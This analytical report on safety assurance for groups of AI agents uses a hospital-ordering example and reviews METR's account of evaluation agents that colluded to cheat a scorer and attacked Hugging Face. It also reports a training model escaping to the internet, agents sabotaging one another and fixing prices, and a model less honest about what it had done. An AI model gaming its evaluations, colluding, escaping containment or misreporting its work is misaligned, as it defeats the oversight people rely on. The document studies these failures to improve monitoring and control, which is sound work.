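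By interacting, the agents turned separate attempts to cheat into organised work. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that came directly or indirectly from the coordinator. Because the results could help the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, which a lone agent would have had no reason to do.

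METR thinks that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the group's results, even if it ran for a long time. It also cautions that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents. The agents' main goal was to find a general way to fool the automated scorer, and they did not find one during the period METR studied.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. After reading a paper about ExploitGym, however, they concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI had not implemented that check. Hundreds of agents shared this mistaken belief, and it helped cause the attack on Hugging Face, which they carried out mainly to learn how the scorer worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in.

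The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* uses this attack and two other incidents to argue that safety often does not carry over from individual agents to groups. The attack is weak evidence for that claim because many of the agents were already trying to cheat before they found the board, and the group made these unsafe agents more dangerous. The attack better supports another of the foundation's points, that copies of a model may go wrong in the same way at the same time.

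OpenAI also had evidence that the isolation assumption was false. Agents began leaving one another notes on the shared service in May, and an internal team noticed around 26 May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert found agents using the service as a message board, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The volume of activity made the service unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents set up the new message board the next day.

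OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how important the communication between agents was. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Staff already knew enough to stop treating the agents as isolated, even though nobody could have predicted each step of the attack in June, so emergent behaviour would not excuse the failure.

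METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The records were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled its investigators. The main numbers are probably about right, since METR traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, but its explanations of why those agents acted as they did are less certain.

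### Smaller tests that could have found the problems

Detecting most of these problems does not require a large simulation. The table lists what a test of one agent would have shown, next to a simple test or check that might have been enough to find the problem.

| Finding | Main cause | Would a test of one agent reveal it? | A simple test or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups overlook decisive facts | Interaction | No | Divide the facts among a few agents |
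| Agents sabotage one another | Configuration error, made worse by interaction | No | Give two agents contradictory instructions |
| Sellers fix prices | Interaction | No | Put two sellers in a simulated market |
| Claude agents steal in a mixed world | Possibly interaction | Not known | Put one agent among scripted thieves |
| Agents flood a queue | Repeated behaviour, possibly with interaction | Partly | Multiply one agent's request rate by the number of agents |
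| Robotaxis wait for help (invented figures) | Repeated behaviour | No | Compare the highest likely demand with the number of helpers |
| Two agents talk for nine days | Configuration error | No | Read the instruction and look for a stopping rule |
| An agent reveals private emails | Single-agent fault | Yes | Ask it for the emails as a stranger |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | All three | Partly | Give one agent an impossible task, and check whether two sandboxes can exchange a message |

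Two agents or fewer would be enough for most of these, and an assessor looking for a particular hazard does not need to test every mixture of models. But it is hard to know in advance which hazard to look for. A test for messages between sandboxes is easy to propose after reading about the Hugging Face incident. A small test also cannot show how often the problem would occur in a large group.

### How far the results apply

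Few of the results can be used to estimate how often harm will occur. Anthropic's experiments on group decisions and shared servers include hundreds of episodes, but its most striking figure for the job queue comes from one run. Shapira and colleagues looked for failures and did not try to estimate their frequency. Their unsuccessful attempts are weak evidence of safety, since several of their researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded.

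Some features of the experiments probably made problems more likely. Anthropic's agents were all copies of Claude with similar instructions, and the company expects agents in the real world to vary more. Many of the researchers in Shapira and colleagues' study were trying to cause trouble, and the agents had very broad permissions. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, which OpenAI says would have identified the activity as unsafe. METR did not test this, but thought that the company's classifiers for cyber misuse would probably have blocked many of the actions.

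Other features of the experiments could have kept problems from appearing. Most of Anthropic's groups of agents worked for hours, while commercial agents may work alongside one another for months. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, people initiated most of the agents' actions and scheduled tasks often failed to run, so the study provides little evidence about how agents behave when left to themselves. One organisation also controlled all the agents in each experiment and could stop them together, whereas a hospital could not control or stop its supplier's agent.

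Companies have since replaced many of these models. Emergence used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Shapira and colleagues used Opus 4.6. Both models did badly in Anthropic's experiment with a conflict over a shared server. Newer models settled that conflict more often, so the older results may overstate how often current agents would fight. But Anthropic found that more capable agents were not always more cooperative, and the Mythos models were often very good at locking the others out. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also recent and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

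An older model's faults matter as long as somebody uses it. A hospital might upgrade its ordering agent every few months and still have to deal with a supplier whose agent runs on a two-year-old model.

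## Assuring one organisation's system when not everything can be foreseen

An organisation that owns every agent can choose the versions, test them together and stop them all at once, whereas a hospital cannot make its supplier replace an old agent. Suppose one health authority runs the twenty hospitals, their ordering agents and the plant that makes the antibiotic. The authority still cannot foresee every theft or every way the agents might react to one another, so its safety argument has to allow for surprises.

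### One analysis for accidents and malice

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control rather than of parts. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. On the ward, the agent is a controller, and one of its commands unlocks the emergency cabinet. The analysts then consider four ways each command could create a hazard.

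| How the command can be unsafe | Example on the ward |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it when someone needs it | A patient in severe pain gets no opioid |
| The agent gives it when it should not | The agent unlocks an opioid that no patient needs |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The cabinet opens ten minutes after an urgent request |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The cabinet stays open after the nurse has taken the dose |

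Next, the analysts look for causes. STPA-Sec, a security extension that Leveson developed with William Young, includes causes that somebody intends. The agent might unlock an opioid that no patient needs because:

- a tired nurse selects the wrong patient;
- the records still list a patient who went home that morning;
- a nurse invents an emergency in order to steal;
- an intruder alters a patient's record.

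In all four cases, the agent acts on false information about the ward and receives nothing that would correct it. One new requirement can therefore address them all. The agent must alert the pharmacist unless, within 30 minutes of each unlocking, someone other than the nurse who requested it confirms that the patient received the dose. This would not prevent a theft, but a thief without an accomplice would trigger an alert after the first stolen dose.

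Safety and security engineers could easily make things worse by working separately. A safety engineer wrote the emergency rule that made the theft easy. A security engineer might require a second badge before the cabinet opens, which would stop the thief but leave a patient in pain on a night when only one nurse is free. If the team puts both hazards in one table, it can see that a fix for one creates the other.

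The same kind of diagram can reveal how agents interact. If analysts draw all twenty agents and the plant in one diagram, they can trace a loop in which a delay causes extra orders and those orders cause more delay. A diagram of one hospital would show only part of that loop.

Analysts using STPA do not have to estimate how often nurses will steal, which is an advantage because nobody can estimate this well. But STPA also gives them no figure for deciding which cause to spend money on first. The analysis takes time from specialists in both fields, who have to repeat some of it whenever the agent's permissions change.

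Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to two systems that use machine learning, one for monitoring drug prescriptions and one for face recognition in criminal justice. In both, the analysts found previously unrecognised hazards arising from the system's social setting. These two cases show that STPA can reveal new hazards, but not how many it misses, and they do not provide evidence for its security extension.

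### Limits in place of forecasts

Even a joint analysis covers only the causes someone thinks of. Runtime assurance relies less on foresight. A monitor compares a measurement with a threshold during operation, and if the measurement crosses it, a simpler, well-understood function takes over.

The threshold must leave enough time for the switch. Suppose a driverless shuttle travels at 10 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It covers 5 metres before the brakes act and 10 metres while braking, so the simple braking function must take over by the time an obstacle is 15 metres away. At 20 metres per second, the distance is 50 metres. If the sensors are reliable only up to 30 metres, the shuttle must not exceed 15 metres per second, which makes journeys slower.

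Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to trust learned components as little as possible. They call a component that checks an AI system in this way a guard. If a guard itself uses AI, a simpler or different system should guard it, and so on down to conventional software. They argue that this structure can give strong assurance for the whole system with only weak assumptions about its AI components. Engineers have used similar methods to include commercial software, and software of uncertain origin, in critical systems. This shows that people can build a critical system with a component they don't trust, but it doesn't show how well the approach works for language models.

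For the health authority, the guard can be a few lines of conventional code that count the units each hospital has ordered beyond its usual 10 a day. When the count reaches 20 units, the code blocks further extra orders and sends the usual order every day until a pharmacist resets the count. If *d* is the original delay in days, *n* the number of hospitals, *c* the cap on each hospital's extra units and *S* the plant's daily output, then:

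total delay ≤ d + n × c / S

With twenty hospitals, a cap of 20 units and an output of 220 units a day, a one-day delay can grow to at most 2.8 days, well within the five-day reserve. Without the cap, the delay would have kept growing. The 2.8-day limit holds whatever rule the agents follow and whichever model they run on, even if they all fail together.

The half-day ordering rule does better when a one-day delay is honestly reported, and the delay then settles at 1.8 days. But under that rule the agents' orders grow with the delay the plant reports, so an intruder can cause more disruption by falsely reporting a longer delay. A false report of a ten-day delay would lead the agents to cause 8.3 days of real delay, whereas the fixed cap would limit it to 1.8 days. The authority can enforce both limits. It should not let the count reset automatically, because an intruder could then report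 one short delay after another.

The cap also blocks orders that a hospital needs. Suppose an outbreak doubles one hospital's use to 20 units a day. Its reserve of 50 units and the 20 extra units would cover the additional demand for a week if deliveries arrived on time. The hospital would then run short unless a pharmacist raised its limit. The authority could instead set one cap of 400 extra units for the whole group, because only the total affects the plant. The hospital with the outbreak could then take 100 units or more, but one faulty agent could also use up the allowance for every hospital.

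### What guards cannot see

A guard can count orders without AI, but many guards have to perceive the world. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is difficult to build a guard for a self-driving car without using machine learning to recognise other vehicles. If the guard shares a camera with the driving software, glare can blind both.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several ways to rely less on a guard's perception, including different types of sensor, several layers of protection and very narrow operating contexts, or "micro-ODDs" (ODD stands for "operational design domain"). For example, a guard for a shuttle in a fenced lane needs to detect only that something is in the lane, not whether it is a child or a dog. This makes the guard more reliable by reducing what the shuttle can do.

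Guards on the ward have a similar limitation. Scales in the cabinet can detect that two doses are missing, but not whether the nurse's emergency was real. A guard can therefore limit how much is stolen more easily than it can identify the thief.

Monitoring can also come too late. The pharmacist can cancel an excessive order, but nobody can recall patients' records once an agent has emailed them to a stranger. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that a likely breach of a critical security boundary was a false alarm, and the company expected them to pause the activity if they could not. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

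OpenAI has since made the final step much faster. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that prevents further output from a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If Control Room becomes unavailable, models receive no permission to continue. But if the August targets still apply, almost an hour could pass before anyone decides to stop a job.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that a strategy of failing and recovering does not directly apply when harm is irreversible, although the same techniques can give early warning of near misses. The authority should therefore separate actions that staff can undo from those they cannot. It could let the agents place capped orders under a monitor, but require a person's approval before an agent sends any record outside the hospital. Approvals take staff time, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests may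 stop reading them, so the list of actions that need approval must be short.

### Testing the assembled system

An authority that owns all twenty agents can run them together before they affect patients. How long the test lasts matters as much as how many agents it includes. If all twenty agents follow the original ordering rule, a one-day delay grows to 2.8 days after one round of extra orders. The reserve still covers this, so a test that stopped there would pass. With twelve agents, the problem takes even longer to appear:

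| Round | Delay added in the round | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.0 day |
| 1 | 1.1 days | 2.1 days |
| 2 | 1.2 days | 3.3 days |
| 3 | 1.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 4 | 1.4 days | 6.0 days |

A tester who checked only whether the reserve ran out would find nothing wrong for three rounds, but one who compared the amounts added could see by the second round that they were growing. Testers should therefore keep running the test until the system settles, and record the trend as well as the result.

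They should also test the guard with the worst agent they can build. For example, they could replace all twenty agents with a script that always orders as much as it can. If the hospitals still order no more than 400 extra units in total, the authority has evidence that covers models it has never tested, so it no longer needs to test thousands of mixtures of models for this hazard. Testers then have to look for ways around the count, such as ordering the same antibiotic under another product code.

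OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company tests its own containment in this way, by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents from which they should be isolated. The attempt to contact other agents tests the assumption that failed before the Hugging Face attack. If the models find no way out, the result applies only to models of about that ability, so the company has to repeat the test as its models improve.

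Whole-system tests are expensive, and even a long series of runs without a failure gives only a loose upper limit on the failure rate, as the 3/*n* rule shows. The authority also has to simulate the plant, the patients and the staff. If every simulated nurse is honest, the authority will learn nothing about theft, however many times it runs the test.

### A safety case that changes with the system

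A safety case for an aircraft or a railway largely stays valid until the next design change. But Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that organisations often build AI applications on another company's model, which may change without notice. They propose linking a safety case's claims to live measurements, so that developers update the argument as results arrive. They applied this approach to a government system that evaluates tenders. The example illustrates how to use the approach but does not show that it prevents harm.

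For the update to matter, the authority has to decide in advance which results would undermine a claim and who must respond.

| Claim | Result that would undermine it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist catches nine wrong doses in ten | She catches fewer than 40 of 50 planted errors in a month | The chief pharmacist adds a second reviewer |
| The agent is the version that passed the tests | It does worse on a fixed set of test requests | The safety engineer returns the ward to manual ordering |
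| Staff notice false emergencies within ten days | Nobody reports a staged one by the tenth day | The head nurse introduces daily stock counts |
| Extra orders cannot add more than 1.8 days of delay | The plant measures a larger increase | The supply manager puts every hospital on its usual order |

In effect, each result in the table is a defeater that the authority has agreed to look for. Stricter limits detect changes sooner but cause more false alarms. If the pharmacist catches 90% of errors, she will catch fewer than 40 out of 50 in only about one month in 100. But if her rate falls to 80%, the authority would detect the change with this limit in only about 42% of months. With a limit of 43, it would detect the change in about 81% of months, but would have a false alarm roughly one month in eight while her rate was still 90%.

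Lee and colleagues also note that many claims about AI are comparisons, such as "no worse than the existing system", because there is no stable standard of correctness. Such a claim can become impossible to check. If the hospital argues that the agent makes no more mistakes than doctors do, and doctors then stop ordering by hand, the hospital no longer has a group to compare the agent with. The authority could keep a few wards on manual ordering, although patients there would miss any benefit from the agent.

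The person named as responsible may be asleep when an alert arrives, so the authority could return a ward to manual ordering automatically if nobody responds within an hour. Stopping the agent is also a hazard, because the agent controls the emergency cabinet. The manual procedure therefore needs its own way to open the cabinet, and staff have to practise using it.

### Releasing the agents in stages

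Staged release limits the harm from whatever the tests missed. The authority could start with only routine orders at four hospitals. As evidence accumulates, it could add more hospitals, and then access to the emergency cabinet. An airline can begin with a small fleet of a new type of aircraft for the same reason.

But if the authority counts only shortages, it can wrongly conclude that adding agents is safe. Suppose it gives the agents the original ordering rule and no cap. With four agents, a one-day delay settles at 1.6 days, and with eight it settles at 3.7 days. No hospital runs out in either stage, so the authority goes ahead with twelve, and the delay then grows without limit. If it had measured how much further delay each day of delay caused, it would have found 0.36 days with four agents and 0.73 days with eight. A straight line through these figures reaches 1 at eleven agents. The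 authority might have to cause a delay deliberately to measure this, since the plant could run on time throughout a trial.

OpenAI's experience with a model for long-running tasks is evidence that limited use can reveal failures that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to the model and then saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. It paused access, built evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. The company explains that persistence gives such a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. This is one company's account of one model, and finding the failures through use meant that staff encountered them in real work.

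A staged release reveals less about deliberate misuse. The four hospitals may not employ a thief, or a thief may wait until the agent controls the cabinet. The authority would have to arrange for staff to attempt thefts at each stage.

Delay can also harm patients. If the agents make fewer mistakes than doctors, patients in the sixteen other hospitals face avoidable errors until the authority extends the release. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow its releases. It decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi that quotes Wall Street Journal reporting, says the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and would push ahead without asking users for permission.

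### When a safety case becomes paperwork

All 14 people on board died when the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, so they were documenting a conclusion they had already reached.

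Leveson's criticism of safety cases helps explain how this can happen. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she would rather have them look for ways it is unsafe, as analysts do in STPA.

Habli and colleagues argue that a safety case is a way of thinking about safety and not simply a document, and that its benefits depend on this mindset. This claim is plausible but hard to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on people who had the wrong mindset. It is more practical to check whether the safety case ever changes a decision. The authority could record each time a result in its table led someone to stop an agent, restrict it or postpone a stage. If years pass without any such decision, either the system is remarkably good or people are ignoring the safety case. Planted errors and staged thefts can help to show which explanation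 is right.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI models as about aviation or nuclear power.

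The proposal followed another failure of containment. On 20 September, a model in training used a network configuration flaw to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI says that its monitor, another model that checks what the model in training does, detected the incident. By then the model had already got out. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, training resumed on 1 October under a stricter limit, with the models cut off from the internet.

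OpenAI's guidelines combine several of the measures the health authority could use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists repeated test attacks on the closed environments where models train, tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. Developers should also track whether models recognise they are being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress.

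IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a process in which several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The leaders responsible for the run would answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and the company would consider this in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause.

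The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases usually support a decision to deploy a system in a given context. During training, the developer controls the context, which is its computers, but the system changes throughout the run. An argument that was sound at the start may fail once the model becomes more capable, so it makes sense that OpenAI would require documentation for *continuing* a run.

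The blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, because management held all the proposed vetoes. He also wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. Aviation's experience with near misses supports this, and the authority's count of blocked orders would serve the same purpose.

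By November, OpenAI had turned part of the proposal into a working rule. When it announced Control Room, it said researchers must link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case, as Raj reported. This makes the safety case harder to ignore, but Control Room checks whether a job is authorised, not whether the argument behind it is sound. On 18 November, OpenAI added that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. All of these reviewers belong to OpenAI or the foundation.

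On 30 November, the company proposed extending the principle to its competitors. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, and wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems. The initial threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI gave the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, since a developer that stops alone can lose ground to its rivals.

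## Assurance when the agents belong to different organisations

A developer can pause its own agents if it doubts them, but it cannot pause a rival's. The twenty hospitals face the same limit if they have no common owner. Suppose each hospital buys its own ordering agent, and a separate company owns the plant that makes the antibiotic. Each hospital can write a good safety case for its own agent, but not for the group, because it would need to know the other hospitals' ordering rules, the current versions of their agents and the plant's capacity. Nobody has to supply this information.

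No hospital can fix the problem alone, either. When all twenty agents follow the original ordering rule, each day of delay causes another 1.82 days. If one hospital switches its agent off, the figure falls only to 1.73, and the delay still grows without limit.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute wrote their framework for the Australian government. They sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common set of rules. In an open environment, agents interact under no common authority.

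| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital example | One health authority owns all the agents | Hospitals and suppliers join a marketplace with rules | Hospitals' agents buy from anyone online |
| Basis for trust | The owner knows where each agent came from | The common rules bind every member | Agents verify each other's claims, or do without trust |
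| Typical failures | Agents misread one another, spread errors or agree on a wrong answer | Agents bluff, collude, exhaust a shared resource or all react at once | Agents use false identities, spread corrupted tools or copy themselves |
| Main controls | Fixed message formats, narrow permissions, tests of the whole system | Agreed definitions, joint tests, monitoring of all members, quotas | Narrow permissions, limits on dealings with strangers, public identity services |
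| Who can act | The owner | Each owner for its own agents, and the members or the marketplace for the rest | Each owner for its own agents, and public services that mostly don't exist yet |

The failures accumulate from one tier to the next, so agents in a marketplace can still misread one another. The tier depends on where an organisation chooses to use its agents, not on how capable they are, but an organisation can change tier without noticing. If a hospital builds an agent to deal with a supplier's staff, and the supplier then lets its own agent write the replies, the hospital no longer controls every agent in the system.

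When one organisation controls the whole system, it can usually fix a problem once somebody finds it. One example is AI Village, a public experiment in which one operator runs agents from several companies that share a chat and a file store. In 2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The operator could have labelled each file with its origin, and it did eventually ban o3.

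Under federated governance, an owner may have no reason to fix a problem. When competing sellers' agents settle on high prices, the sellers profit at their customers' expense. Reid and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues' finding that margins at German petrol stations rose by roughly 36% after two or three competing stations adopted pricing algorithms, even though the algorithms had no way to communicate. Those algorithms were not language models, but sellers using language-model agents would have the same incentive. The marketplace's rules therefore have to require controls that no seller would choose for itself.

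Members of a marketplace also must agree on what terms mean. If a hospital's agent takes "deadline" to mean the day a medicine arrives, and the supplier's agent takes it to mean the day the medicine leaves the plant, both can fill in the same form correctly and the ward can still run out. An agreed definition prevents this, and the marketplace can reject messages that leave a required field blank.

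Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat every unknown agent in an open environment as potentially hostile. They cite Riegler and Gautam, who counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for visiting agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An organisation can respond by giving its agent a very narrow job, which is the obvious choice for a hospital buying antibiotics. To give the agent more freedom, it has to rely on what Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance, in which many independent bodies voluntarily adopt compatible standards.

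The framework is most useful for showing who can act. It does not measure how well the controls work, and Reid and colleagues present their list as a selection. They also leave out failures in which a person breaks the agreed rules, such as when a hospital manager joins the marketplace to hoard and resell antibiotics. A marketplace that adopted the framework would therefore still need a separate plan for deliberate misuse by its members.

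### One failure in all three tiers

Suppose a false message about a one-day delay leads the twenty hospitals' agents to order extra stock, and the extra orders cause a real delay of 1.8 days. The hospitals would want to know who was responsible.

If one health authority owns everything, its investigators can read all the records. They still need each running copy of an agent to have its own identity and a named person responsible for it. If all twenty agents log in through the same account, the records will show what the account did but not which agent did it.

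With complete records, the authority can identify who sent the false message, but it may not be able to single out any hospital. If any one hospital had not placed its extra order, the others would still have added 1.73 days, compared with 1.82 for all of them together. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, because the harm comes from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive. They recommend deciding in advance who is accountable. The authority could make its supply manager responsible for the total of all extra orders, whichever agents place them.

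If the hospitals are separate members of a marketplace, each has only its own records. The hospitals' records show a message from the supplier's agent, and the supplier's records show that the agent sent nothing. To compare them, investigators need both sides to use the same identifiers for agents and messages. Reid and colleagues suggest that each member sign its records cryptographically. A signature shows who vouched for a record and whether anyone has changed it since, but the record may have been false from the start. If the marketplace carried the message, its own copy could settle the dispute.

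In an open environment, the message might come from an account that claimed to represent the supplier and has since disappeared. The hospitals can prove what their own agents received and did, but they may never learn who sent the message. Better records afterwards would not solve this, so the hospitals would have had to limit the damage beforehand, for example by ignoring delay reports from unverified accounts and capping extra orders.

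### Dividing the work between developers and deployers

A hospital that deploys an agent controls different things from the company that developed it. The table divides two tasks between them. The first is keeping a group of agents stable, which means preventing failures caused by their interactions. The second is making agents resilient, so that they can withstand, detect and recover from attacks.

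| | Keeping the group stable | Resisting attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | | Tests the model against attacks before release |
| Agent developer | Sets rules for how agents delegate tasks and share information; analyses how errors spread, build up and feed back | Keeps testing the agent against hostile people and hostile agents as its abilities change |
| Deployer | Stays within the developer's limits; tests agents together even if each has passed alone | Tests its own connections to tools and outside services, including what happens if one is compromised |
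| Several parties together | Design controls for failures that compound or coincide; test across deployments that share a model or tool | Exchange information about threats |

The agent developer may be the only party that knows how many hospitals use the same agent, so it is in the best position to ask what would happen if they all received the same delay report. The hospital knows which supplier messages its agent reads and which cabinet the agent can open, so it should test whether a corrupted message can open the cabinet. The hospital should also include staff with valid badges among its hostile testers, because tests limited to outsiders would miss the nurse.

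The last row is the weakest because no organisation is responsible for it. Everyone can agree that somebody should test agents that share a supplier, but each party can reasonably expect another to pay. Commercial secrecy makes joint tests even harder. Engineers also have less experience with these tasks than with restricting a single agent's permissions, for which ordinary computer security has well-established tools.

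### Agent identity

A hospital that could check an agent's identity before trading with it would know which organisation to hold responsible. Parts of a system for checking agents' identities exist. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases, and the merchant and the banks can recognise that an agent made them. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its requests to websites, so a website can distinguish it from an impostor. China is developing national standards for agents' identity codes.

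These schemes cover only the people and companies that use them. Reid and colleagues compare this gap with one that websites used to have. A website needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and these certificates became nearly universal after an organisation called Let's Encrypt began issuing them automatically and for free. Agents have no equivalent issuer. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body might be best placed to create one, but none has taken on the task.

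An identity system can fail if one person can obtain many identities. Suppose a seller registers four agents, and three of them praise the fourth. A hospital's agent that relies on recommendations would count three satisfied customers when there are none. On Moltbook, researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 agents per person. It is fine for one person to own many agents, but a reputation system should not count those agents' recommendations as independent opinions.

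The issuer of an agent's credentials could require proof of the owner's identity, such as a government document. This would make it harder for one owner to pose as many, but it would also give the issuer power to exclude people and perhaps to track what their agents do. Stolen credentials are another problem, because everyone who might accept one has to learn that it is no longer valid. Short expiry dates limit the damage but work poorly for agents that run for months. Even a perfect system would show only whose agent it is, and an agent with valid credentials could still cause harm.

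### Shared records and incident reports

Many organisations already keep records of what their own agents do, but joining those records across organisations is mostly still a proposal. For example, a marketplace could require its members to record each order's number, the agent that placed it, the time and the message that prompted it.

Who keeps the records matters because a supplier that could read every hospital's records would know which hospital was about to run out and could charge it more. The hospitals could instead keep the records themselves and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each one with a neutral body. A fingerprint is a short string calculated from the record, and any change to the record produces a different string. After an accident, the hospital hands over the record, and investigators check that it still matches the fingerprint. This protects the hospital's privacy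 until an investigation begins, but it doesn't stop the hospital from recording something false or leaving an order out.

Incident reports are meant to warn organisations that had no part in the incident. The three public collections are the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. According to Reid and colleagues, they record harm only after it becomes public. The less dramatic failures that organisations discover internally are missing, partly because companies fear for their reputations.

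A hospital whose software blocked a dangerous order would have useful information for the other nineteen hospitals but little reason to share it. Hospitals might report less to a regulator that could fine them, and an association of suppliers collecting the reports might play down its members' faults. A neutral body that promised confidentiality would probably receive more candid reports, although the public would learn less. The body would also have to withhold details of any working attack until other hospitals had protected themselves.

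### Common test environments

Researchers are building environments in which agents from different developers compete and cooperate. A marketplace could go further by running a copy of its own market and requiring members to test their agents there before they trade. In the hospital example, the marketplace operator would report a one-day delay in the copy and measure how much further delay the agents caused. The operator would not need to know how any agent worked internally.

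Members could cheat by submitting a more cautious agent for the test than the one they use. The operator could compare fingerprints of the tested software and the software in use, but this would not reveal a change to a language model that runs on another company's computers. An agent might also behave differently if it recognised the test. Random checks on the live market would help with both problems, because the operator could compare each agent's real orders with its orders in the test.

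Rivals could misuse a shared test to learn how an agent bargains. If a supplier saw that a hospital's agent always accepted the third offer, it would make two bad offers first. The test's operator could give each member only its own results and the group's totals, but the members would then have to trust the operator with everyone's strategy.

In an open environment, no operator can gather all the participants for a joint test. A hospital can instead test its agent against simulated counterparts, including copies of its own agent. Reid and colleagues consider this less valid than a joint test because the result depends on the hospital's assumptions about agents it has never encountered.

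### The power to pause activity

Financial exchanges can already pause trading, as the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did with E-mini futures during the Flash Crash. An antibiotic marketplace could stop only the extra orders once they reached 200 units, and let the usual orders continue while staff reviewed the situation. The extra orders could then add at most 0.9 days of delay, and no ward would lose its normal supply.

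Someone could abuse this by ordering 200 extra units just to trigger the pause. A hospital with a real outbreak would then be unable to order more. The marketplace therefore needs staff on duty who have the authority to approve exceptions.

Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the exact trigger for such limits from participants, because agents could otherwise learn to stay just below it. But a hidden trigger makes it hard for a hospital to tell whether the operator paused everyone's orders for good reason or to favour one member. An independent auditor who knew the trigger could check this without revealing it to participants.

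Pauses are harder to coordinate when organisations use several marketplaces. If the hospitals bought through three, each with its own limit of 200 units, the agents could order 600 extra units from the same plant and add 2.7 days of delay. The three operators would need to share a running total and a single limit. For agents in general, no body has brought operators together to agree on joint pauses. Reid and colleagues also note that an operator's legal protection would be unclear if its pause interrupted other people's business.

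### What European law requires

The AI Act places its main duties on individual providers and deployers. Its definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, and several other provisions are relevant to groups of agents. If the ward's agent counts as a high-risk system, Article 15 requires it to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interacting with people or other systems. Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires that people be able to interrupt it. These duties take effect in stages.

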